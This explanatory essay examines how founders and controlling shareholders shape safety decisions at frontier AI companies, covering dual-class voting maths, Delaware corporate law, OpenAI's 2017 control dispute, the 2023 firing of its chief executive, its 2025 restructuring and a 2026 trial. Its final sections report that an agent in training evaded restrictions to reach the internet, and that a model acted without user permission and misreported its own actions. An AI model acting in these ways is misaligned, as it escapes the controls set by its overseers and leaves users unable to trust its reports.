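# Founder and controlling-shareholder power over safety decisions at frontier AI companies

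## How voting control of a company works and which safety decisions it reaches

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The main American ones are OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, which belongs to the rocket company SpaceX. At several of them, one founder or a small group of founders holds enough votes to choose the board of directors, which in turn chooses who runs the company. A person or group with that power is called a controlling shareholder.

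Whoever runs a frontier developer also makes its safety decisions, which cover training, testing, releasing, restricting or pausing a model, and the rules, staff and money devoted to its safety. Much of this is voluntary. A developer may publish a safety framework that sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold, but the company can usually rewrite it. Critics of founder control object that it lets a few people whom nobody can remove take risks on everyone's behalf. Defenders answer that a founder whom investors cannot remove is free to keep a safety promise that costs money. Both arguments depend on how voting control affects safety decisions.

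### From shareholders to the chief executive

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. The chief executive, directly or through staff, decides which models the company trains and which it releases.

Shareholders generally control a company's operations only through its board. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter places a company's business under the direction of its board unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and section 142 leaves the choice of officers to the bylaws or the board. Many large American companies incorporate in Delaware, and every other state has an equivalent of section 141, according to a law textbook on Open Casebook. So a shareholder with every vote in a company could not, as a shareholder, order its engineers to halt a training run. The shareholder would have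 to elect directors who would give the order or appoint a chief executive to give it.

Much of the power of shareholders' votes comes from the ability to remove directors. In Delaware, the holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove one director or the whole board, with or without cause. Some companies, however, stagger their boards, so that only a third of the directors stand for election each year. Shareholders can then normally remove a director only for cause, and a new majority holder may need two annual elections to replace most of the board. Where the charter lets one class of shares elect particular directors, only that class can remove them without cause.

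When a founder is both controlling shareholder and chief executive, the directors must supervise someone who can elect and remove them. They keep their legal powers and could still vote to dismiss the founder as chief executive, but the founder could then replace them with new directors, who could give the founder the job back. How quickly this happens depends on the charter and bylaws, but directors who can foresee it have little reason to dismiss the founder.

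### The arithmetic of dual-class shares

A founder can control a listed company while owning far less than half of it. The usual device is dual-class shares, meaning two or more classes of stock with different numbers of votes per share. The founder keeps super-voting shares, commonly with ten votes each, and the public buys shares with one vote each. If the founder holds $b$ shares of $k$ votes each, and everyone else holds $a$ ordinary shares, the founder's share of the votes is

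$$\frac{kb}{kb+a}.$$

The founder has a majority when $kb$ is greater than $a$. Since $a$ equals all the shares minus $b$, this is the same as saying that $(k+1)b$ must exceed the total number of shares, or

$$\frac{b}{a+b} > \frac{1}{k+1}.$$

If super-voting shares carry ten votes each and ordinary shares carry one, the super-voting shares hold a majority of the votes once they make up more than one eleventh of all shares, about 9.1%. *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (Bebchuk and Kastiel, 2019) gives the example of a company with 1,000 shares, in which 91 super-voting shares outvote 909 ordinary ones by 910 to 909.

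Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder holds 13 that carry ten votes each, and the other 87 carry one vote each. The founder then casts 130 of 217 votes, or about 60%, which is 47 percentage points more than the founder's 13% ownership stake. If the company loses a billion dollars of value, the founder bears 130 million of it. The company could issue another 42 ordinary shares before the founder lost the majority. That margin matters in a business that keeps selling stock to pay for computing power.

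More votes per share push the threshold down quickly. Renaissance Capital, a firm that researches stock-market listings, describes ten to one as the usual ratio and twenty to one as a more extreme one, at which a founder needs just under 4.8% of the shares. The software company C3.ai gave certain insiders stock with 50 votes per share, and the energy company TerraForm Global went to 100. By the formula, one person holding all such shares would need about 2% and 1% of the company. American exchanges set no limit on the ratio. (Bebchuk and Kastiel print 18.2% as the threshold for a five-to-one ratio; the formula gives 16.7%.)

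A founder can gain a majority of votes without buying any shares. Super-voting shares often turn into ordinary shares when their holder sells them, so when early investors sell, the remaining shareholders hold a larger percentage of the votes. Suppose a founder holds ten super-voting shares with ten votes each, the early investors together hold another ten, and the public holds 80 ordinary shares with one vote each. The founder has 100 of 280 votes, about 36%. After the investors sell, their shares carry one vote each, and the founder has 100 of 190 votes, about 53%.

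Some arrangements fall outside the formula. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold the public shares with no votes, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that its two founders could each sell down from about 18% of the company to 1.4% and still control it together. A charter can also guarantee a group a fixed share of the votes or board seats. The Ford family has 40% of the votes at Ford Motor Company regardless of how much stock it owns, so it kept that share as its stake fell from 12% in 1956 to 1.78% in early 2015. The family behind the New York Times Company elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that Anthropic's founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters.

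### Why technology founders get these terms

Dual-class listings used to be rare. Ritter (2026), in *Initial Public Offerings*, found that they made up 10.3% of American listings between 1980 and 2025, but in 2025 alone they made up 15 of the 31 technology listings and 22 of the 59 others. Adams and Ferreira (2026), in *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, used their own database and found that recent dual-class listings are concentrated among founder-led, venture-backed technology companies.

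Founders' bargaining power explains a good part of this. *The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) summarises research by four law and finance scholars on listings from 1994 to 2019. When venture funds had more money to invest in an industry, founders there got more control and a wider gap between their votes and their ownership. The same measures did not predict dual-class control by anyone other than a founder. Cheap cloud computing also strengthened founders' position after 2006 by cutting the cost of starting a software company, so they needed investors less and could ask more of them.

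The cloud-computing explanation doesn't fit frontier developers well, because training their models costs enormous sums of money. Competition among investors to provide that money is a more likely cause.

### What the law does to a controller's freedom

Directors and officers, and in some circumstances controlling shareholders, owe a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty towards the company and its shareholders. This duty restrains self-dealing much more than risk-taking. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume in the directors' favour when they review an ordinary business decision, and a model release that turns out badly would usually count as one.

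Delaware has special rules for deals between a company and its controller, and for deals that give the controller a benefit other shareholders do not get. The Delaware Code protects such a deal from most lawsuits if a committee of disinterested directors approves it, if a majority of the votes cast by disinterested shareholders are in favor, or if the deal is fair. These rules would cover buying computing power from another company that the founder owns, but not shortening a safety test to beat a competitor, unless the founder gained something separately. In that role, a controlling shareholder is liable for money damages only for disloyalty, bad faith or an improper personal benefit, not for carelessness. A founder who is also a director or officer has further duties in those posts.

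Shareholders enforce many of these duties through derivative suits, which they bring on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. The claim belongs to the company, so any damages go to the company, and the shareholder must normally first ask the board to sue or show that asking would be futile. The threat of a suit gives a controller a reason to have conflicted deals approved properly, but it is a weak check on a safety decision that gives no one a particular financial benefit.

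A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public purpose written into its charter. The form protects a controller who wants to put safety ahead of profit, because shareholders cannot complain merely that the directors gave up some money, but it does little to compel other controllers to do the same. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, directors owe no duty to the public because of its interest in the stated purpose, and a disinterested, informed decision satisfies their duties unless no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

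Only shareholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over the balance. At a private company worth $100 billion, that is a $2 billion stake. Once the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, so many more shareholders could sue the directors.

Stock exchanges add their own rules but relax them for controlled companies, where a single person, group or company holds more than half the votes for directors. NYSE's *Listed Company Manual* (2026) excuses these companies from having a majority of independent directors and independent committees to nominate directors and set executives' pay. The controller, such as a founder, can therefore fill most of the board with colleagues and friends. The audit committee must stay independent, but its work centres on the accounts. According to Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), controlled companies on both NYSE and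 Nasdaq must still hold executive sessions, where directors meet without managers.

A sunset clause is a charter rule that can end a controller's power by turning super-voting shares into ordinary ones after a set time, such as ten years from the listing, or after an event, such as the founder selling most of his or her stake. Research posted on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that founders have been slower than other controllers to accept time limits. Clauses tied to the size of a stake are often too loose to have much effect. At Snap, for example, a founder loses his special votes only when he holds less than 30% of the super-voting shares he had at the listing.

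### Which safety decisions reach the board

Company law has no rule specifically about training runs or model releases. Wolters Kluwer's *Powers and duties of corporation directors and officers* (2026) describes a customary division of labour in which the board makes major policy and business decisions, and the officers run daily operations and carry out what the board decides. At a frontier developer, this division would work roughly as follows, though any company can arrange matters differently.

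- Starting or stopping a training run normally stays with the chief executive. The board comes in when the run needs a large new commitment of money, or when a pause would last long enough to change the company's plans.
- Releasing or withholding a model also stays with the chief executive, who may tell the board beforehand. A release that the company's own tests mark as unusually dangerous is a natural matter for the board, but only a rule in the charter, the bylaws or the safety framework guarantees that it gets there.
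- Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, lets outsiders run and alter it, and the developer cannot call the copies back. A general policy of publishing weights is major business strategy and should reach the board. The chief executive normally decides about each model within that policy.
- Amending the safety framework is a change of policy, so it normally belongs with the board. If the framework does not require the board's approval, though, the chief executive may be able to make the change alone.
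- Funding safety staff reaches the board only as part of the annual budget. The chief executive decides how many researchers and how much computing power the safety teams get, and can shrink a team without a board vote.
- Disclosing incidents begins with the chief executive and the company's lawyers. Serious ones normally go to the board as well, because they can bring lawsuits and regulators. Where a statute requires a report, neither has a free choice.

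Most of these decisions are therefore made below the level of shareholders, or even directors. Directors learn about a model's dangers mainly from the people who built it, and the Delaware Code fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees. A board can get independent advice by setting up a safety committee with its own staff and advisers, but a controlling shareholder elects the board that appoints the committee.

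### Votes, office and loyalty

Votes are one source of power over safety decisions. They determine who sits on the board, but their effect is slow and indirect, and a controlling shareholder with no job at the company has to act through other people. A founder in this position can choose a cautious or reckless chief executive but may learn about a particular release only afterwards.

Executive office gives faster control than voting shares. The chief executive can delay a release with a message to staff and needs no shares to do it, but holds the post only as long as the board allows. Under the Delaware Code, a person who has at least a third of the votes and authority over the management of the business counts as a controlling stockholder if the two together give that person power equivalent to a majority of the votes.

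Control of a company also depends on the loyalty of its staff and funders, which its charter doesn't record. A frontier developer needs researchers who could find work at a competitor, and investors and cloud companies that pay for or supply its computing power. If enough of them would follow a dismissed chief executive, the directors may be unable in practice to use their right to dismiss, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. Staff and funders can also oppose a founder. Researchers who think a release is unsafe can resign regardless of who holds the shares, and a funder can refuse the next round of money.

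## The 2017–2018 dispute over who would control OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, so it had no shareholders to elect its board. Its founders included Elon Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla; Sam Altman, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator; Greg Brockman; and the researcher Ilya Sutskever. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most tasks, and to prevent any one company or person from controlling it. In 2017 they decided they needed a for-profit company to fund the work, and they quarrelled over how much of it Musk would control.

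Much of the evidence is in emails that OpenAI (2024) published while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk. OpenAI chose which emails to publish and blacked out parts of them, but Musk later acknowledged in court that the founders had considered giving him majority control.

### The nonprofit and its need for money

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November he proposed a board of himself, Musk and Sutskever, who would elect two outsiders. He also planned a bylaw requiring the board's consent before the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. Musk replied that an ordinary corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably work better.

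Musk was worried at the time about Demis Hassabis, who led Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Tom's Hardware reported on emails from 2016 in which Musk said he feared DeepMind would create an AI dictatorship.

By 2017 the founders had concluded that progress depended on computing power. In July Sutskever asked to increase OpenAI's graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 and estimated that the hardware for AGI might cost up to $10 billion. As a nonprofit, OpenAI could not sell shares to raise money. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever agreed with Musk that a nonprofit had been right early on but might not be any more. On 11 August an OpenAI program beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk told the others that night to take the next step.

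### What Musk asked for

Musk wanted most of the equity. Altman testified that Musk first demanded 90%, according to Arab News' *Musk ‘wanted 90 percent’ of OpenAI, Altman tells feisty tech titan trial* (2026). By 4 September, Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, was telling Brockman that Musk sounded fairly firm on 50–60%. OpenAI's leaders say Musk told them he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars.

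Musk also wanted to be chief executive, and so did Altman. Brockman later testified that the others would not accept Musk's terms at a meeting in August. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk became so angry that he stood up and stormed around the table. OpenAI wrote in a March 2024 post that Musk withheld funding during the negotiations and that Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs.

Musk outlined a board structure in an email to Sutskever on 13 September. The first investment round, mostly Musk's money, would carry the right to appoint four directors, though he did not expect to fill those seats at once. The common shareholders would elect three, at first Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company" but that "this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 or perhaps 16 people as investors and independent directors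 joined, reducing his four seats from 57% of the board to 33% or 25%. He called 25% the least he would be comfortable with. All but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove any later director.

Two days later Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation, Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to hold the new business.

### The email of 20 September 2017

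On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been close to a final commitment the day before, but had then realised they were making a mistake.

Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he did not want such control, but they thought his behaviour in the negotiations suggested otherwise. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also saying that he hated the job. They feared that as the company approached AGI he would decide to keep control, even if he did not intend to in 2017.

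Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once a company was on track to AGI, it would matter much more than any individual who left. They said they shared Musk's fear of a dictatorship under Hassabis, and argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose, especially when another structure could avoid the danger.

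In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever questioned Altman's motives. They could not see why the CEO title mattered so much to him, and they noted that his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also credited him with holding firm on long-term control when they were ready to ignore the question, and admitted that they had let the prospect of money in two or three years drive their decisions.

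Musk answered within minutes that he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying with the nonprofit. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

In this exchange, the founders were arguing about who would have the final say on future safety tests and releases, not about any particular one.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

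Musk kept asking for more control after the for-profit plan collapsed. In October, according to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis relayed his terms for continuing with the nonprofit. He wanted two more board seats, and he wanted Brockman and Sutskever to promise to stay for a time and not recruit colleagues away, but they never agreed.

Musk then proposed that OpenAI join Tesla, which would give it a budget of a billion dollars immediately and much more later. The founders would then have worked at a company he already ran. Brockman and Sutskever had also pointed out in their September email, when discussing buying the chip company Cerebras through Tesla, that Tesla's duty to maximise its shareholders' returns did not fit OpenAI's mission. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla either.

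On 31 January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The only remedies he saw were a major expansion of OpenAI or of Tesla's own AI work. He resigned as co-chair in February, told the staff to go ahead with their own plan for raising billions, and said that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant against Google at zero without dramatic change.

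OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit in March 2019, with a cap on investors' profits, and Microsoft invested its first billion dollars that year.

### The 2026 trial

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by turning a charity into a business, and Microsoft of helping them. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. She called it a toss-up whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust and noted evidence that he had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026.

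Testifying at trial about the 2017 talks, Musk said that "initial control would make sense" for someone who was providing almost all the money, and that he would have lost control as other investors joined. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI’s Other Leaders* (2026) reported that he described the talks as mere brainstorming. He thought the others had gone back on an agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

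Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. According to Altman, when the other founders asked what would happen to Musk's control if he died, Musk answered that maybe he should pass it to his children. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports this testimony and adds that Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination attacking Altman's honesty.

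Both sides had much to gain from their accounts. Musk owned a competitor, xAI, which he founded as a for-profit company in 2023. A victory for Musk could have removed Altman and Brockman, dismantled OpenAI's for-profit business and moved up to $150 billion into its nonprofit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). The money would not have gone to Musk, but the damage to a competitor might have been worth a lot to him. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reported that OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested Musk worried most about safety when someone else was in charge. Musk agreed under questioning that running an AI company for profit creates some safety risk, including at xAI.

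Altman and Brockman were defending their jobs and their company. Presenting the quarrel as a refusal to give AGI to one man helped them because it made their later conversion of the nonprofit look principled. Brockman's private diary from 2017 complicates this account. The Republic reported that he mused about becoming a billionaire, and in November he wrote that "the true answer is that we want him out". He also wrote that he could not tell Musk they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they converted it three months later "then it was a lie". OpenAI's leaders say they never made that commitment.

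Sutskever also had a financial interest, since his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, according to The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). But he was not an ally of Altman's, and had spent a year gathering evidence of Altman's alleged dishonesty before the board removed Altman in 2023. The 2017 emails are better evidence than anyone's testimony because they predate the lawsuit.

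On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The claims against Microsoft also failed. The jurors answered only questions about filing deadlines, according to The Decoder, so the court did not decide whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity.

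Musk said that he would appeal. The judge suggested that he would find it difficult, because the date on which his time ran out was a question of fact and The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) quotes her as seeing substantial evidence for the jury's answer. (An appeal by xAI that made news in July 2026 belongs to a separate case about trade secrets.)

### Would Musk's control have faded?

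Musk did not invent the claim about dilution for the trial, since he made it in his email of 13 September 2017. It is also plausible as far as his shares are concerned. Suppose that he held a fraction $s$ of the company, that every share carried one vote, and that he bought none of the new shares. He would lose his majority once the company had issued new shares equal to a fraction $n$ of the existing ones, where

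$$n > 2s - 1.$$

With 55% of the shares, Musk would lose his majority once the company issued 10% more shares to other investors, and with 60%, once it issued 20% more. A company that needed billions of dollars would probably have issued that many soon.

Under Musk's proposal, once he had filled his four seats on a board of seven, adding an eighth director would have taken six votes, so any two of his appointees could have blocked it. The other three founders could also have blocked a new director, but a deadlock would have left Musk with his majority. His email contained no clause ending his right to four seats. Investors might have insisted on their own seats before putting in money, and Musk might have agreed, but nothing in the proposal would have required him to.

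Musk wrote that email late at night, said in it that he was very tired, and called the plan only approximately right. The email doesn't prove that he meant to keep control. But someone who meant to keep control could easily promise in writing to give it up, so if Altman's testimony about the contract is true, the others had good reason to worry.

### Can a structure bind the people who run it?

Brockman and Sutskever's argument does not depend on Musk's character, so it is hard to answer with assurances about his intentions. It also applies to anyone else who might have held that control, including Altman and the two of them. They seem to have recognized this, since in the same email they offered to give up equity and personal control and to make themselves easy to fire.

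Musk's prediction that OpenAI could not compete without his plan proved wrong. OpenAI raised enough money to stay at the frontier without a single controlling shareholder. According to Courthouse News, its for-profit company was worth more than $800 billion by the time of the trial, and had received about $175 billion in investment, including the value of the nonprofit's intellectual property.

Brockman and Sutskever's claim that some other structure could avoid the danger was weaker. They did not describe one, and a charter or board can check a powerful leader only if it works when the leader resists. OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but he returned five days later after employees protested. This supports Musk's point about the power of people who can leave, although in this case they used it to restore a chief executive.

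## OpenAI since 2023: a chief executive without voting control

The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 had more legal power over its company than most boards, and Altman lacked the votes to replace it. The original nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the for-profit arm, and investors in that arm could not elect or remove the nonprofit's directors. According to *Non-profit motives*, an article from that month, the board had six members. Three were founders (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who co-founded the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of the directors could add or remove members, and the board answered to no one outside it.

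The nonprofit had this control despite owning very little of the equity. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by a former OpenAI employee and advocacy groups, cites press reports that the nonprofit's stake in the for-profit arm was about 2% in 2023. The nonprofit also had a right to any profits above the investors' caps. The outside directors owned no equity, so they had no financial reason to protect the share price.

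### Five days in November 2023

The three outsiders needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them. On Friday 17 November they removed Altman as chief executive and as a director, and Brockman as chairman. They wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this made their job harder, but they gave no examples. OpenAI (2023) published the statement and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

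Brockman resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relayed a report that three more people had left by the evening, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, at first accepted the change. O'Brien (2023) quoted Microsoft as saying it remained committed to Murati and her team.

Murati then tried to bring Altman and Brockman back. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch, but he threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

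On Monday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees eventually signed a letter to the board, threatening to follow Altman and Brockman unless the directors resigned and reinstated both men. They wrote that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone at OpenAI. Sutskever also signed and said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

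The employees also had money at stake. Many were about to sell shares in a deal, led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. A mass resignation would probably have ended the deal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined as chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined as a director. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024.

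### How the staff defeated the board

The directors could fire Altman, but they could not stop researchers from leaving or Microsoft from withdrawing its computing power, and OpenAI's value lay largely in those two things. Employees had good reason to do whatever they expected most of their colleagues to do, since resigning alone would have achieved little and shares in a company without its staff would be worth little. The letter showed everyone how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft's offer gave them somewhere to go together. The board then had to choose between taking Altman back and running a company with hardly any staff.

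The board's duty was to humanity, so it could legally have let the company collapse. But the company's researchers would probably have continued their work at Microsoft, where the nonprofit would have had no say over safety. Even directors who cared only about the mission therefore had a reason to give in.

Altman didn't have the votes to elect a new board, so he needed hundreds of employees to take his side. His position is therefore less secure than a controlling shareholder's, because employees who protected him once might not do so again.

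### Did the board fail to explain itself?

Another reading of these events is that the board had enough power but wasted it by explaining itself badly. Microsoft's first statement fits this reading, since OpenAI's most important funder was apparently willing to work with Murati. The behaviour of the two interim chief executives fits it too. The directors had chosen both, but within days Murati was working for Altman's return and Shear was demanding evidence. The directors could have shown Sutskever's evidence against Altman at least to Shear and Microsoft.

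But Brockman and three others left within hours, before the board could explain much. The share sale also gave employees a reason to want Altman back whatever he had done. A fuller account might have kept Microsoft neutral and persuaded some employees to wait, but nobody can tell whether it would have persuaded enough of them, or how many of those who signed would have left. The two readings also overlap, because if a board can dismiss a chief executive only when it convinces the staff, its power depends on their consent as well as on its bylaws.

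The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal. The review, which ended in March 2024, found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The lawyers concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

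The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a board dismissed a chief executive over a dangerous model. Employees might be more willing to support directors who could point to a failed safety test. Candour still matters for safety, because directors depend on the chief executive to tell them what the tests found.

### The restructuring of October 2025

The dismissal and Altman's return set off an effort to change OpenAI's structure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that would run the business, leaving the nonprofit to do charitable work in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, could have challenged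 the plan in court. In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Axios wrote that this left Altman only partway to his goal of separating the business from the nonprofit.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the for-profit became OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the equity at closing (then worth about $130 billion), Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held 47%. The Foundation will receive additional shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

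All these holders have the same type of stock, and the investors' profit caps are gone. The Foundation's control comes from special rights that only it holds. It alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and it can replace them at any time. Microsoft has slightly more equity but no such right, and its influence comes mainly from its contracts. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

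Shareholders can also remove directors of OpenAI Group by a two-thirds vote, according to Not For Private Gain, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation holds a fraction $f$ of the shares and opposes a removal, the fraction of all the other shares that must support it is

$$\frac{2/3}{1-f}.$$

This assumes one vote per share. With the Foundation's original 26% stake, holders of about 90% of the other shares would have to vote for removal, so they could not succeed without Microsoft. That percentage falls as OpenAI sells stock. In March 2026 it raised $110 billion at a valuation of $840 billion. If the Foundation bought none of the new shares, its stake would have fallen to about 23% and the required percentage to about 87%. Even with enough votes, shareholders could only remove directors, and the Foundation would choose their successors.

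The attorneys general set conditions for not opposing the plan. On safety and security, OpenAI Group's directors must consider only the mission, rather than balancing it against shareholders' interests as they usually would, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and a second Foundation director also had to be off that board within a year.

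Delaware's attorney general can enforce these terms because the office represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. If the Foundation's directors allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons, the attorney general could in principle take them to court. OpenAI's senior executives must be available to meet the two offices at least quarterly, and OpenAI must give 21 days' notice of any transaction that narrows the Foundation's rights.

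### Two boards with mostly the same people

Critics doubted that the Foundation would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

The Foundation has eleven directors, including Altman, and nine of them also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026. Most of the directors who are supposed to supervise the company from outside therefore also run it. D'Angelo is the only remaining director of the four who dismissed Altman.

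Not For Private Gain argues that if these directors come to put the company first, the Foundation's right to hire and fire them will no longer work as a check. It would then mainly protect the directors, and with them OpenAI's own leadership, from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

The warrant for extra shares pays out only after enormous growth, so it may also tempt the Foundation to prefer speed. The group doubts that part-time directors can oversee a company with thousands of employees unless the safety committee has full-time staff and outside experts.

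OpenAI Group has some safeguards against capture. Most of its directors must be independent of management, and Altman may not sit on the committee that nominates directors or the one that sets pay. But the board itself decides which directors count as independent.

Christiano's appointment is a better sign. He helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback at OpenAI, which he left in 2021. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he saw a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI in the very near term, and that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. He would be an odd choice for a committee meant only to approve management's decisions. But he is only one member, and the committee's votes are not public.

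### Who stopped training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra?

In September 2026 OpenAI made two expensive safety decisions within days of each other. On 20 September an agent in training got past restrictions meant to keep it off the internet and reached a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with software tools, until it had added safeguards. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives this sequence.

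On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. This was not the model involved in the training incident. In tests, Astra sometimes went ahead with work without asking the user's permission, and it did not always report truthfully what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

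Press accounts attribute both decisions to the company, and OpenAI does not appear to have said which person or body made them. Its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, gives the best indication. According to Stokel-Walker, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, then Altman or someone he designates decides whether it is safe enough to release. Сизов (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, wrote that the safety committee has the final say on releases. Both descriptions can be right if Altman decides first and the committee can overrule him.

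There is no public evidence that the committee or either board ordered the pause or stopped the release. According to the same report, Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's safety incidents by the time Christiano joined. The committee may have acted privately, or executives may have held the model back because they expected a veto. Given the framework, though, Altman or his delegate most likely accepted the safety staff's advice.

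If so, these decisions show that a chief executive without voting control can give up a release for safety reasons, but not that anyone at OpenAI could make him do it. They therefore do not answer Weissman's objection.

Shelving the release was also a smaller sacrifice than it might have been, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more GPT-6 models the week before, and a spokesperson said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Pausing work on its most capable models was probably a bigger sacrifice, although outsiders cannot measure it.

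### The delayed listing and Altman's missing shares

OpenAI announced on 8 June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing. Altman argued in a post the same day that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, as Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reported. In August the finance chief, Sarah Friar, reportedly told employees that a listing was likely in 2027, or sooner if business went well. In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman* quotes him as calling it "an ill-advised moment to go public", given everything happening with safety.

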